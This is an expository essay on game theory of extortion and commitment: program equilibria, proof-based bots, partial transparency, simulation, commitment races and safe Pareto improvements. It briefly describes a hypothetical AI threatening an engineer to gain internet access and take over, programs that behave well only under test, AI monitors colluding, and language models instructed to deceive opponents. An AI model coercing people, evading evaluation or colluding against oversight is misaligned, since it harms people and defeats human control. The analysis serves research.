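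The same reasoning shows how often Bob can pay Alice without encouraging threats. If he pays just under a third of the time, her threat earns her nothing on average. If she threatens him anyway, he keeps almost $3,000 on average, whereas he would lose everything if he always refused. The counterthreat lets him pay more often, almost 5/7 of the time, and raises his average to about $6,140.

In Chicken, a driver whose opponent has committed to going straight can swerve up to ten times in eleven and still keep the opponent's average payoff to no more than 0, which is what each driver would get if both swerved.

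Bob has to know how much Alice would lose if her threat failed. If she lost nothing by pressing the button, any chance of payment would make the threat profitable, so he could never safely pay. He also has to let chance decide whether he pays, and then abide by the result. When the result is to refuse, he would rather pay, just as Alice would rather not press the button after he refuses. He therefore needs a commitment device or a settled disposition to follow the rule.

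Randomly rejecting unfair offers removes the incentive to make them only if the proposer cannot make another offer after a rejection. Suppose he asks for $9 out of $10 and the responder accepts five times in nine. He gets $5 on average, the same as from an even split. If he can offer an even split whenever she rejects, and she accepts it, his average rises to $7.22.

DiGiovanni criticizes the claim that agents can solve bargaining problems by committing to fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He thinks this would work only if almost all capable agents adopted the same policy, or if an agent's opponents adapted to whatever policy it had, and he finds neither assumption plausible. Even agents with the same decision theory may model a problem differently, or may have learned to bargain against different opponents. An agent that has mostly met compliant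 opponents may reasonably demand $9 and accept the risk of rejection.

The rule is particularly weak against a greedy agent. Demanding $9 from responders who follow it yields just under $5 on average, so the greedy agent loses almost nothing compared with asking for a fair split. If even a few responders in the population give in to the demand, it becomes profitable. Punishing unfair offers more heavily would correct this, but it would also destroy more deals between agents who honestly disagree about what is fair.

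Yudkowsky applies the rule to machines as well. If someone designed a robot to reject every offer below $9, he recommends offering it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time. If people always gave in to simple machines, their opponents would build such machines or become like them. But nobody should turn down a harvest because a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field isn't responding to anyone's policy. Bob must therefore be able to tell whether an obstacle exists because someone expected him to give way.

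### When predicting well is a disadvantage

Baumann mentions an argument that when one agent can predict the other much better than the other can predict it, this can help the worse predictor. The better predictor sees the other's commitments and adapts to them, while the worse predictor sees no commitments to adapt to.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, invented by Vladimir Slepnev, in which being predictable gives a human bargaining power over a machine. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The machine can simulate the human completely and follows updateless decision theory. The human knows only that the machine is a very good predictor. He writes 9 because he expects the machine to foresee this and write 1. It does, so he receives $9 and the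 machine receives $1.

Kokotajlo notes that committing "first" in such cases has little to do with clock time. Even if the players write their numbers simultaneously, the human is effectively first because the machine chooses after learning his number, which doesn't depend on the machine's.

The "agent simulates predictor" problem shows that even an agent designed to act on good policies can fall into this trap. It is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if he expected it to take both. Normally the predictor understands the agent better than the agent understands him, so an agent that reliably takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

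*Example decision theory problem* is about Gary Drescher's variant, in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor.

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what he has put in the opaque box.
2. It treats this as a fixed fact. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but he knows in general terms how it reasons and can work out that it will take both boxes.
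4. He leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that was too slow to simulate the predictor, and that reliably took one box, would have received $1,000,000. Updateless decision theory does not automatically prevent a faster agent from missing out on this money, because an agent that has calculated the prediction, rather than observed it, may no longer regard it as depending on its own choice.

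Suppose that Bob can simulate Alice, but she knows only that he will look at what she has done and then adapt. She sets up her machine, and he sees this, treats it as a fact, and pays. If their abilities are reversed, Bob adopts a policy of refusing, and Alice simulates him, finds that no threat would work, and leaves him alone. In both cases the worse predictor has the advantage, whether as threatener or target.

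This advantage disappears if the worse predictor hasn't really committed. If Alice's machine has a hidden off switch that she would use, Bob's simulation will reveal it and he will refuse. Baumann imagines an AI system that orders an engineer to connect it to the internet and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help. The AI may predict the engineer far better than he can predict it, which should help him if he has firmly resolved to refuse. But Baumann suspects that the AI could make most unprepared people give in. If the engineer would give in, the AI can simply foresee that its threat will work. His best hope may then be that the AI would have no reason to kill him once it had taken over.

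The better predictor may also act before the other agent commits. If Bob foresees that Alice is about to set up a machine, he can visibly lock his money away first. Predicting her commitment harms him only if he does so too late to prevent it.

Finally, the better predictor may refuse to adapt to what it foresees. If the machine in the number game always wrote 5, a human who wrote 9 would get nothing. The human can count on $5 by writing 5, so 9 is worth writing only if the machine gives way more than five times in nine. Yudkowsky's rule gives the same figure for a 9 to 1 split.

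Vladimir Nesov suggested a similar approach to Drescher's problem. The agent could make its decision using only a small part of its computing power, before it works out what the predictor has done. A slower predictor could then follow its reasoning and see that it will take one box. The agent can still learn the prediction, as long as it doesn't use it for this decision. But an agent that ignores a prediction loses money when the other side's choice really is fixed. If the human has written 9 because it is his lucky number, the machine gets $1 if it adapts and nothing if it doesn't.

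## Agents that can read or simulate each other

Suppose Alice and Bob each leave their decision to a computer program that can read the other program's code before it acts. Neither of them can intervene once the programs are running. The program that decides whether to press the button is then Alice's commitment device, so she needs no separate machine or forfeit. Bob's program can read hers, so he doesn't have to guess at her disposition.

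### Programs as strategies

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz builds on the idea, which he traces to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player submits a program whose output is the player's action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which players choose programs instead of actions.

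In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier each player gets 3. If one player submitted a different program instead, the other player's program would defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

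Tennenholtz shows that programs can support many other outcomes in the same way. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it makes its best reply. Each program can play its part in an agreed outcome if all the programs match, and otherwise help hold the player whose program differs to that player's floor. Any outcome the players can produce by choosing their actions independently, including at random, is then an equilibrium outcome if each player gets at least its floor.

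### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends this result to conditional commitments in general, including those made through contracts, lawyers and newspaper advertisements. Such commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices keeps both promises. The paper avoids this problem by making each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the other player's action. A shop's advertisement would have to specify a price for every advertisement its rival might run.

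For any two-player game, there is a set of commitment devices whose equilibria cover every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what that player can guarantee alone. Players can also decline to commit and simply choose an action.

1. Each player's device names a joint plan, which may depend on chance, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action.
2. If both devices name the same plan, they add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to settle whatever the plan leaves to chance. A player who picks its number at random makes every result equally likely, so the other player cannot rig the draw.
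3. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback action. The players have chosen these, at random if necessary, to hold each other to their floors.
4. A player who names a different plan therefore gets no more than its floor, so it cannot gain by abandoning a plan that gives it at least that much.

The shared draw in step 2 lets players reach outcomes that they cannot reach with Tennenholtz's construction. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Players who randomize independently can get at most 3⅛ each, but a shared coin toss to decide who fights gives them 5 each on average.

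These results are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that many game theorists knew before anyone published it. They establish which outcomes are possible, but not which one will happen. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The buyer and seller can talk beforehand and will probably agree on a contract. An extortionist and her target can also talk, but they disagree about which contract to sign.

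### Two equilibria again

Alice's floor is $10,000, because she can always choose not to press the button. Bob's is zero, because she can press it whatever he does. If Bob can pay any amount, the folk theorem implies that every payment from zero to his entire $10,000 can occur in equilibrium. In some equilibria, Bob pays and still risks losing everything. For example, he pays $1,000 and Alice's program then presses the button if a coin lands heads, which leaves her with $10,750 on average and him with $4,500. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because he would then lose everything and she would lose his payment.

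Four simple programs are enough to show the conflict when the demand is fixed at $1,000. Each cell gives Alice's final holdings first.

| | Bob's program pays if Alice's would press after a refusal | Bob's program always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program always presses after a refusal | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice's program threatens Bob only if his would pay | Not determined | $10,000, $10,000 |

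The top left and bottom right cells are both program equilibria, just as the matching policies were both equilibria earlier. In the top left cell, Alice's program must really be one that would press, because Bob's program would detect any other and refuse.

Selten's test no longer rules out the equilibrium in which Bob pays. It ruled out Alice's plan to press because she would reconsider after a refusal, but her program follows the plan even if Bob refuses. Transparency makes both her threat and Bob's refusal credible, so it doesn't determine who wins.

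Each equilibrium needs only one program to read the other. In one, Bob pays because his program can read Alice's, and in the other, Alice leaves him alone because her program can read his. If neither program adapts, Alice presses the button and Bob is ruined. If both try to adapt, their instructions don't determine the outcome. Alice's program threatens Bob if his would pay, and his pays if hers would press. These instructions are consistent with an outcome where she threatens and he pays, and also with one where neither happens. If each program tried to predict the other by running it, they would never finish.

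### Programs that look for proofs

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program contains an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria very brittle in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that simulate the other program instead of comparing its text, and so treat programs that act alike the same way. One way to stop two such programs from simulating each other forever is to give each a small chance of cooperating without simulating the other. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates in this way, and each program above it copies that choice.

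A program can also reason about the other program's code. The main example in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell introduced in 2022. DupocBot looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when the other program is certain to cooperate too.

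Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".
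2. If the statement had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The proof system can verify step 2.
4. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the statement therefore has a short enough proof. Both copies find it and cooperate.

The reverse program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns one program into the other and every proof into a valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

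These results don't depend on payoffs, so they also apply to Alice's button, though Duclaux and colleagues do not discuss extortion. Suppose Bob's program pays only if it can prove that Alice's program would press the button after a refusal.

- If Alice's program is prepared to press only when it can prove that Bob's would pay, the two programs are in the same position as two DupocBots. She threatens him and he pays. This fills the undetermined cell in the table in Alice's favour.
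- If Alice's program is prepared to press unless it can prove that Bob's would refuse, the programs are in the position of DupocBot and CupodBot. Bob refuses, Alice presses and he is ruined.

Bob can avoid ruin in the second case by reversing his rule, so that his program pays unless it can prove that Alice's wouldn't press. The programs then match two CupodBots, which defect against each other, so Bob refuses and Alice's program would not press. Whether he pays, loses everything or keeps his money can therefore depend on what each program does when it finds no proof. Always refusing would protect him from an Alice who presses only after proving that he would pay, but it would ruin him if her program always pressed.

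### Partial transparency

Agents will often know something about each other without being able to read each other's code. A company may let outsiders put questions to its AI system without showing them how it works, or two agents may know only that the same company built them. Duclaux and colleagues describe such cases with transparency maps. For each program Alice might submit, Bob's map specifies his program's belief about it, which is a probability distribution over the possible programs. Alice's program is fully transparent if the map always identifies it exactly. If the map gives the same belief whatever she submits, Bob's program learns nothing about hers. Alice has a similar map for Bob's programs.

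A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other program believes. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, there must be another program that takes this action on receiving this belief and looks the same to the opponent as the original.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. Suppose that in a pure program equilibrium one player's action is not a best reply to the other's. That player could then swap in a program that makes the best reply and looks the same. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, which is impossible in an equilibrium.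 Conversely, if two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, two programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium.

We have to infer what the theorem implies for the button. The original game has a Nash equilibrium in which Alice plans to press and Bob pays, so the theorem doesn't rule out payment. But that equilibrium exists only because her plan costs nothing when he pays. Suppose a program that is prepared to press costs $1 more than one that isn't. If Bob is going to pay, Alice does better to save the dollar, and if she isn't prepared to press, he does better to refuse. The only Nash equilibrium without randomization is then the one in which he refuses, so if both can deviate undetectably, he never pays in a program equilibrium of this kind. With full transparency, he could still end up paying, because his program would detect it if she saved the dollar.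 Partial information helps Alice only if it reveals whether her program would press, and knowing the program's author or length may reveal nothing about that.

Testing has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an opponent sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can change its behaviour on all other inputs undetected. If Alice's program can tell a test from a real refusal, it can hold firm in every test and back down when Bob really refuses, so Bob should ignore the tests. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the worry that AI systems may recognize when someone is evaluating them.

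Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always makes more outcomes possible. A more informative map helps programs detect deviations, but it also changes the beliefs they receive and so may change what they do. An outcome that is stable under one map might therefore not be stable under a more informative one.

In computer experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, cooperation emerged once transparency reached a threshold, which was higher when programs required more confidence to cooperate. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removed. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent with which it would cooperate. When the required confidence was 80 per cent and the maps grouped programs by behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully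 cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which more successful programs spread reached it. The threshold was 0.14 when the required confidence was 50 per cent, and full transparency when programs required certainty.

Some outcomes for the eight programs depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The experiments did not directly test extortion, where the two sides disagree about which equilibrium they want. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about cooperation itself, because AI systems meant to check each other's work might collude.

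### Paying to simulate

Reading or running another agent's code may take substantial resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. The other player cannot tell whether it has been simulated.

In their main example, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI system manage her money. If the system is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes everything, including the profit, for a total of $150,000. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can spend $7,000 to simulate the system first, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats 7 per cent of the time and she simulates the system five times in six, trusting it without simulation otherwise. Compared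 with making no deal, she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

When simulation gets cheaper, the company cheats less often, but she doesn't simulate more often. The company gets $25,000 by being honest, and $150,000 by cheating if she trusts it blindly, so it is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she trusts it blindly one time in six, whatever the price of simulation. If the price falls to $1,000, the company cheats 1 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent. The equilibrium in which she refuses to deal with the company remains even if simulation is free, because she gains nothing by simulating a company that is certain to cheat.

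Simulation can also shift bargaining power towards the simulated player. Kovařík and colleagues show that if someone subsidizes simulation enough that the simulator gains from it whatever it finds, the simulated player can in effect commit first. In Chicken and similar games, this eliminates the equilibrium that favours the simulator. In the button game, whichever of Alice and Bob is simulated would have the advantage that the worse predictor had in the earlier examples.

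Even free and voluntary simulation can hurt the simulator. In one example, the simulator gets 2 and its opponent gets 1 when simulation is impossible. Free simulation creates another equilibrium in which the simulator gets 1 and the opponent gets 2, because the opponent can now choose an action that makes sense only if the simulator can foresee it.

In another example, simulation hurts both players. One proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The other would keep its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Guessing the password would be too risky, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the proposer could easily simulate its partner, it would learn the password and steal the money. The partner foresees this and turns down the business, so both get nothing.

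The harm in this example comes from theft, not a threat. The model also leaves out one way simulation might enable extortion, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns. If Alice simulates Bob and discovers that he is a refuser, she cannot press the button anyway to discourage refusing. They acknowledge this limitation. Their results also depend on the simulation being genuine. The simulated party might supply fake code, change the code afterwards, or build an agent that can tell when it is being simulated.

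### Revealing information on conditions

Transparency can expose secrets as well as commitments. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) discuss two countries on the verge of war over territory. One offers to divide it, but doesn't know whether the other's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that only a country with a weak army would accept, so a country with a strong army goes to war.

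The strong country could prevent the war by letting inspectors see its army. But the country has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would learn which. The other country would not risk a surprise attack if it had to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspections would show it where to strike, so the strong country may prefer to keep its secrets and fight.

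DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem with a device that reveals information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions. The strong country could admit the inspectors only if the other country had bound itself to offer an acceptable division and not to attack the weak point. With any other device, the other country would learn nothing. This secrecy is part of the punishment, because a country that breaks the agreement may do less damage if it remains uncertain.

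DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games where players have devices that let them make commitments and verifiably disclose private information. Any outcome the players could produce together, including any efficient one, is possible in equilibrium if each player expects at least what it could get if the others punished it while keeping their private information from it. Earlier results on commitment without verifiable disclosure also required that no player could gain by misrepresenting its private information. This requirement is unnecessary here because the devices reveal either the truth or nothing.

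Conditional disclosure could similarly protect a target of extortion. Bob might have to reveal his finances to make an honest deal, but an extortionist could use the same information to decide how much to demand. A device that opened his books only to programs that would never threaten him would let him make the deal without this risk. It would not stop an extortionist who already knew enough to threaten him. The folk theorem for conditional disclosure, like other folk theorems, also allows bad equilibria as well as good ones.

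### Language models that write the programs

Few existing agents can read each other in the way these theories assume. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. Code isn't always informative either, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025). That paper proposes that agents write their strategies as ordinary programs, which language models can read and respond to.

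Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the code contained no comments or revealing class names. When they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent. Models made more mistakes about strategies that involved chance.

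Current models would probably do better, but the question was easier than the one Bob faces because the opponent never varied its behaviour. Even a fairly accurate reader might not protect him. If 12 per cent of the programs it classified as harmless would press the button, Bob would do better to pay regardless of the classification, because that exceeds his critical risk of 10 per cent. Alice could then collect $1,000 with a program that would never press the button.

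Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some copies were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each match lasted ten stages, and before each stage after the first, the models saw the program their opponent had used in the previous one. The base game was either the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players on a grid collect coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each pairing was run ten times.

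The models responded to each other's code. After the first stage, another language model judged only 9.9 per cent of the new programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The programs themselves examined the opponent's code mostly in the first stage. Later, the models studied earlier programs between stages and wrote new ones that relied more on how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and often ended up as variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

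Deceptive models attempted the most exploitation and were the only ones to feint often, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread, the pure score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. The models could not demand payment by threatening costly harm in either game, so the experiment did not test whether a model would write Alice's program or Bob's.

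## When both sides can commit

Suppose Alice can buy a machine that will press her button, and Bob can lock his money away. As before, whoever learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose has to adapt to it. If neither can see what the other has done, the machine may ruin Bob without Alice gaining anything.

Committing blindly suits Alice better than Bob. The risk is worth taking for her if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that he is still free to pay. Bob gains nothing, because a commitment to refuse cannot deter Alice if she doesn't know about it.

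In Chicken, either driver might gain by committing to drive straight. Suppose each can throw out the steering wheel without seeing whether the other has done so, and both swerve if neither does. The payoffs are then the same as in the original game, so choosing whether to commit is itself a game of Chicken. Being able to commit settles who swerves only if one driver can throw out the wheel, and be seen to have done so, before the other commits.

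### Threatening a threatener

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies agents who commit one after another in a fixed order. An absolute commitment is irrevocable and can depend on what the other agents commit to. The paper's main application is smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that their creators can no longer control.

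The secret letters that each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of nuclear submarines illustrate why the order of commitment matters. The letters tell the commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate could deter an enemy who knew about it. But suppose the enemy has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the prime minister orders retaliation. Ordering it would then bring on an attack, and forbidding it would leave Britain vulnerable. A prime minister who could commit first would make the demands instead.

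Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if giving the players such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium outcomes unchanged. Alice's button game isn't resilient, because a commitment by Alice alone changes the outcome. They also describe a three-player game in which two commitments change the outcome, although no single commitment does.

In this game, the threatener moves first. She can let the target choose between the status quo and surrender, or she can let a bystander choose between a mild and a harsh punishment. The labels are added here for clarity, but the preferences are those in the original example.

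| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatener | Surrender | Status quo | Mild punishment | Harsh punishment |
| Target | Status quo | Mild punishment | Surrender | Harsh punishment |
| Bystander | Status quo | Harsh punishment | Mild punishment | Surrender |

Without commitments, the threatener lets the target choose, and the target picks the status quo. Being the only one able to commit doesn't help the threatener, because she moves before the target chooses. But if the target can commit after she does, she can threaten to let the bystander choose unless the target binds itself to surrender. The bystander would choose the harsh punishment, so the target complies. The target's ability to commit makes it vulnerable, because it lets the threatener demand a binding surrender before she moves.

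The bystander can prevent this by committing, before the threatener does, to choose the mild punishment if she makes her threat. The target would then rather be punished than surrender, so the threat would fail and she doesn't make it. If the bystander commits last, it cannot help, because it prefers the harsh punishment once the target has refused. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that adding a commitment in last place never makes a vulnerable game resilient.

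They found a similar weakness in a published escrow contract, a program that holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. If the seller commits first and the buyer second, the seller can refuse to send the item unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing its delivery and losing his deposit. The buyer complies if the item is worth more to him than the price and deposit combined. The seller gains nothing, so the attack requires some malice. A second contract resists it by sending disputes to an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes, which gives the seller a reason to avoid false disputes.

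### The race to be first

Landis and Schwartzbach take the order of commitments as given. If agents can influence the order, each may try to commit first. Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* can be set out in five steps.

1. A compliant agent adapts to every commitment it has learned of.
2. An agent that commits before learning of a compliant opponent's commitments can therefore control much of what the opponent does.
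3. An agent that waits may learn of a commitment and have to adapt to it.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit earlier than it otherwise would, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to.
5. If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and neither can back down.

"First" here refers to what each agent knew when it committed. In the number game, the human's choice came first because the machine adapted to it. An agent can therefore lose the chance to commit first by working out what its opponent will do, because in doing so it learns about the opponent's commitments.

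In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AI systems both punish bullying but define it by different bargaining solutions. Either system might have chosen a more tolerant rule if it had first studied what others consider fair. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Both do better if they keep passing, but each wants to claim the larger share just before the other does.

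One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself for life by changing its code, whereas people can rarely make such commitments at will. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, or may care less about their reputations. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he says he holds his claims weakly.

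### Would capable agents race?

Yudkowsky doubts that rational agents would race to commit first. If Bob accepts unfair demands only some of the time, a person who commits to taking $6 of a $10 pot gets no more on average than by asking for $5, however early they commit.

This is a good reply if the other side expects Bob to follow that rule. If it has already committed in the belief that he would give way, the rule comes too late to deter it. In Chicken, a driver who follows the rule against an opponent who can no longer swerve crashes about one time in eleven and averages −1.8, compared with −1 for always swerving. Bob is also not a compliant agent if he follows the rule, so Yudkowsky's reply does not refute Kokotajlo's argument about compliant agents. They disagree mainly about how likely powerful AI systems are to be compliant.

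*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would not need to rush its commitments. An agent can think for as long as it likes, as long as it commits before it examines the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for anyone else to simulate.

Two such agents might still make demands that overlap, so the proposal includes a penalty that grows with the overlap. Suppose each commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 per cent. The second penalty discourages an agent from demanding 70 per cent, hoping that the other will accept 30. Without it, the agent would keep 49 per cent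 even if the other refused.

If each side demands *d* percentage points more than half, each gets 50 − 3*d* per cent. If both demand 60 per cent, each gets 20 per cent, and if both demand two-thirds, each gets nothing. The scheme therefore works well only if both sides have similar ideas of what is fair.

Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Bob's commitment includes an exception, under which he gives way to anyone who bound themselves irrevocably without knowing about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged those people, since they didn't know about it, and it saves him from a pointless fight. But if sensible agents include such an exception, an agent that commits early, without knowing about it, will win, and the race to commit first begins again. The author still thinks the scheme could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

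### Commitments that can be reopened

Perhaps agents could commit early but revise their commitments if they had overlooked something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) develops this idea for updateless agents, which keep to the policy that looked best at the start. Such an agent may commit before it has thought of some possibility, such as an opponent with an unfamiliar idea of fairness.

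In their example, a driver plays Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, against a predictor who can foresee her policy. She plans to go straight whatever happens, because she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead, the predictor goes straight. She now realizes for the first time that some predictors might be "crazy", meaning they go straight regardless of what they foresee.

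A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps going. An open-minded agent works out what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, then follows the policy she would have chosen with that probability. If it is above one in ten, she swerves.

However, a normal predictor can foresee this too. It goes straight to make her consider that it might be crazy, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that refuses to revise its policy when that would make it exploitable, but this agent crashes into predictors that really are crazy. They show that no rule can always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that looks best in light of the new possibility. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

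Updatelessness leaves much of the problem unsolved. An agent that ignores what it learns about its opponent has to rely on its early guesses. If two updateless drivers with the same payoffs each initially put the chance that the other will never swerve below one in ten, both go straight and crash. An agent also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

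### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that cannot agree on who should give way may still be able to make a clash less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is a Pareto improvement no matter how the original game would have gone.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Both players get 3 if they swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, since swerving is always better for it, but conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8.

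If each player expects to win and get 5, they cannot agree on a single outcome, because no outcome gives both of them 5. They can instead agree to play a "token game". Each secretly writes down "straight" or "swerve", they reveal their choices together, and binding commitments determine what they then do. The table shows the original payoffs, then the new ones, with the first player's payoff listed first in each pair.

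| | Second writes "straight" | Second writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First writes "straight" | −9, −9 becomes −2, −2 | 5, 1 becomes 5, 3 |
| First writes "swerve" | 1, 5 becomes 3, 5 | 3, 3 becomes 4, 4 |

If both write "swerve", for example, the second player concedes and the first pays it 4. If both write "straight", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

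Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. This doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so each has the same reasons as before to go straight or swerve. The same player wins, the winner still gets 5, and the loser does better. The players don't need to agree on what would have happened in the original game.

Making the crash less harmful without changing the other payoffs could lower both players' average payoffs. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each originally goes straight one time in six and receives 2.67 on average. If only the crash payoff rose to −2, each would go straight two times in five and receive 2.2 on average. In the token game, each still goes straight one time in six, and the average payoff rises to 3.83.

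The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same strategic structure in the same way, which real agents may not do. It also requires commitments that the players can trust. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore focuses on commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. A court could enforce these commitments, or the players might keep them to protect their reputations.

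In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) sees such changes as a promising way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, because they need not shift bargaining power or require agreement on what is fair. He warns that AI systems or their overseers might rule out these changes by making incompatible commitments first, or might weaken other parties' incentives to take part. For example, if Alice demanded more whenever she expected a clash to be less harmful, Bob might do better to refuse the arrangement.

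### Surrogate goals

Someone who delegates decisions to an AI agent can apply the same idea to threats by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an additional goal that a threatener can target without hurting anyone else. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this approach in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

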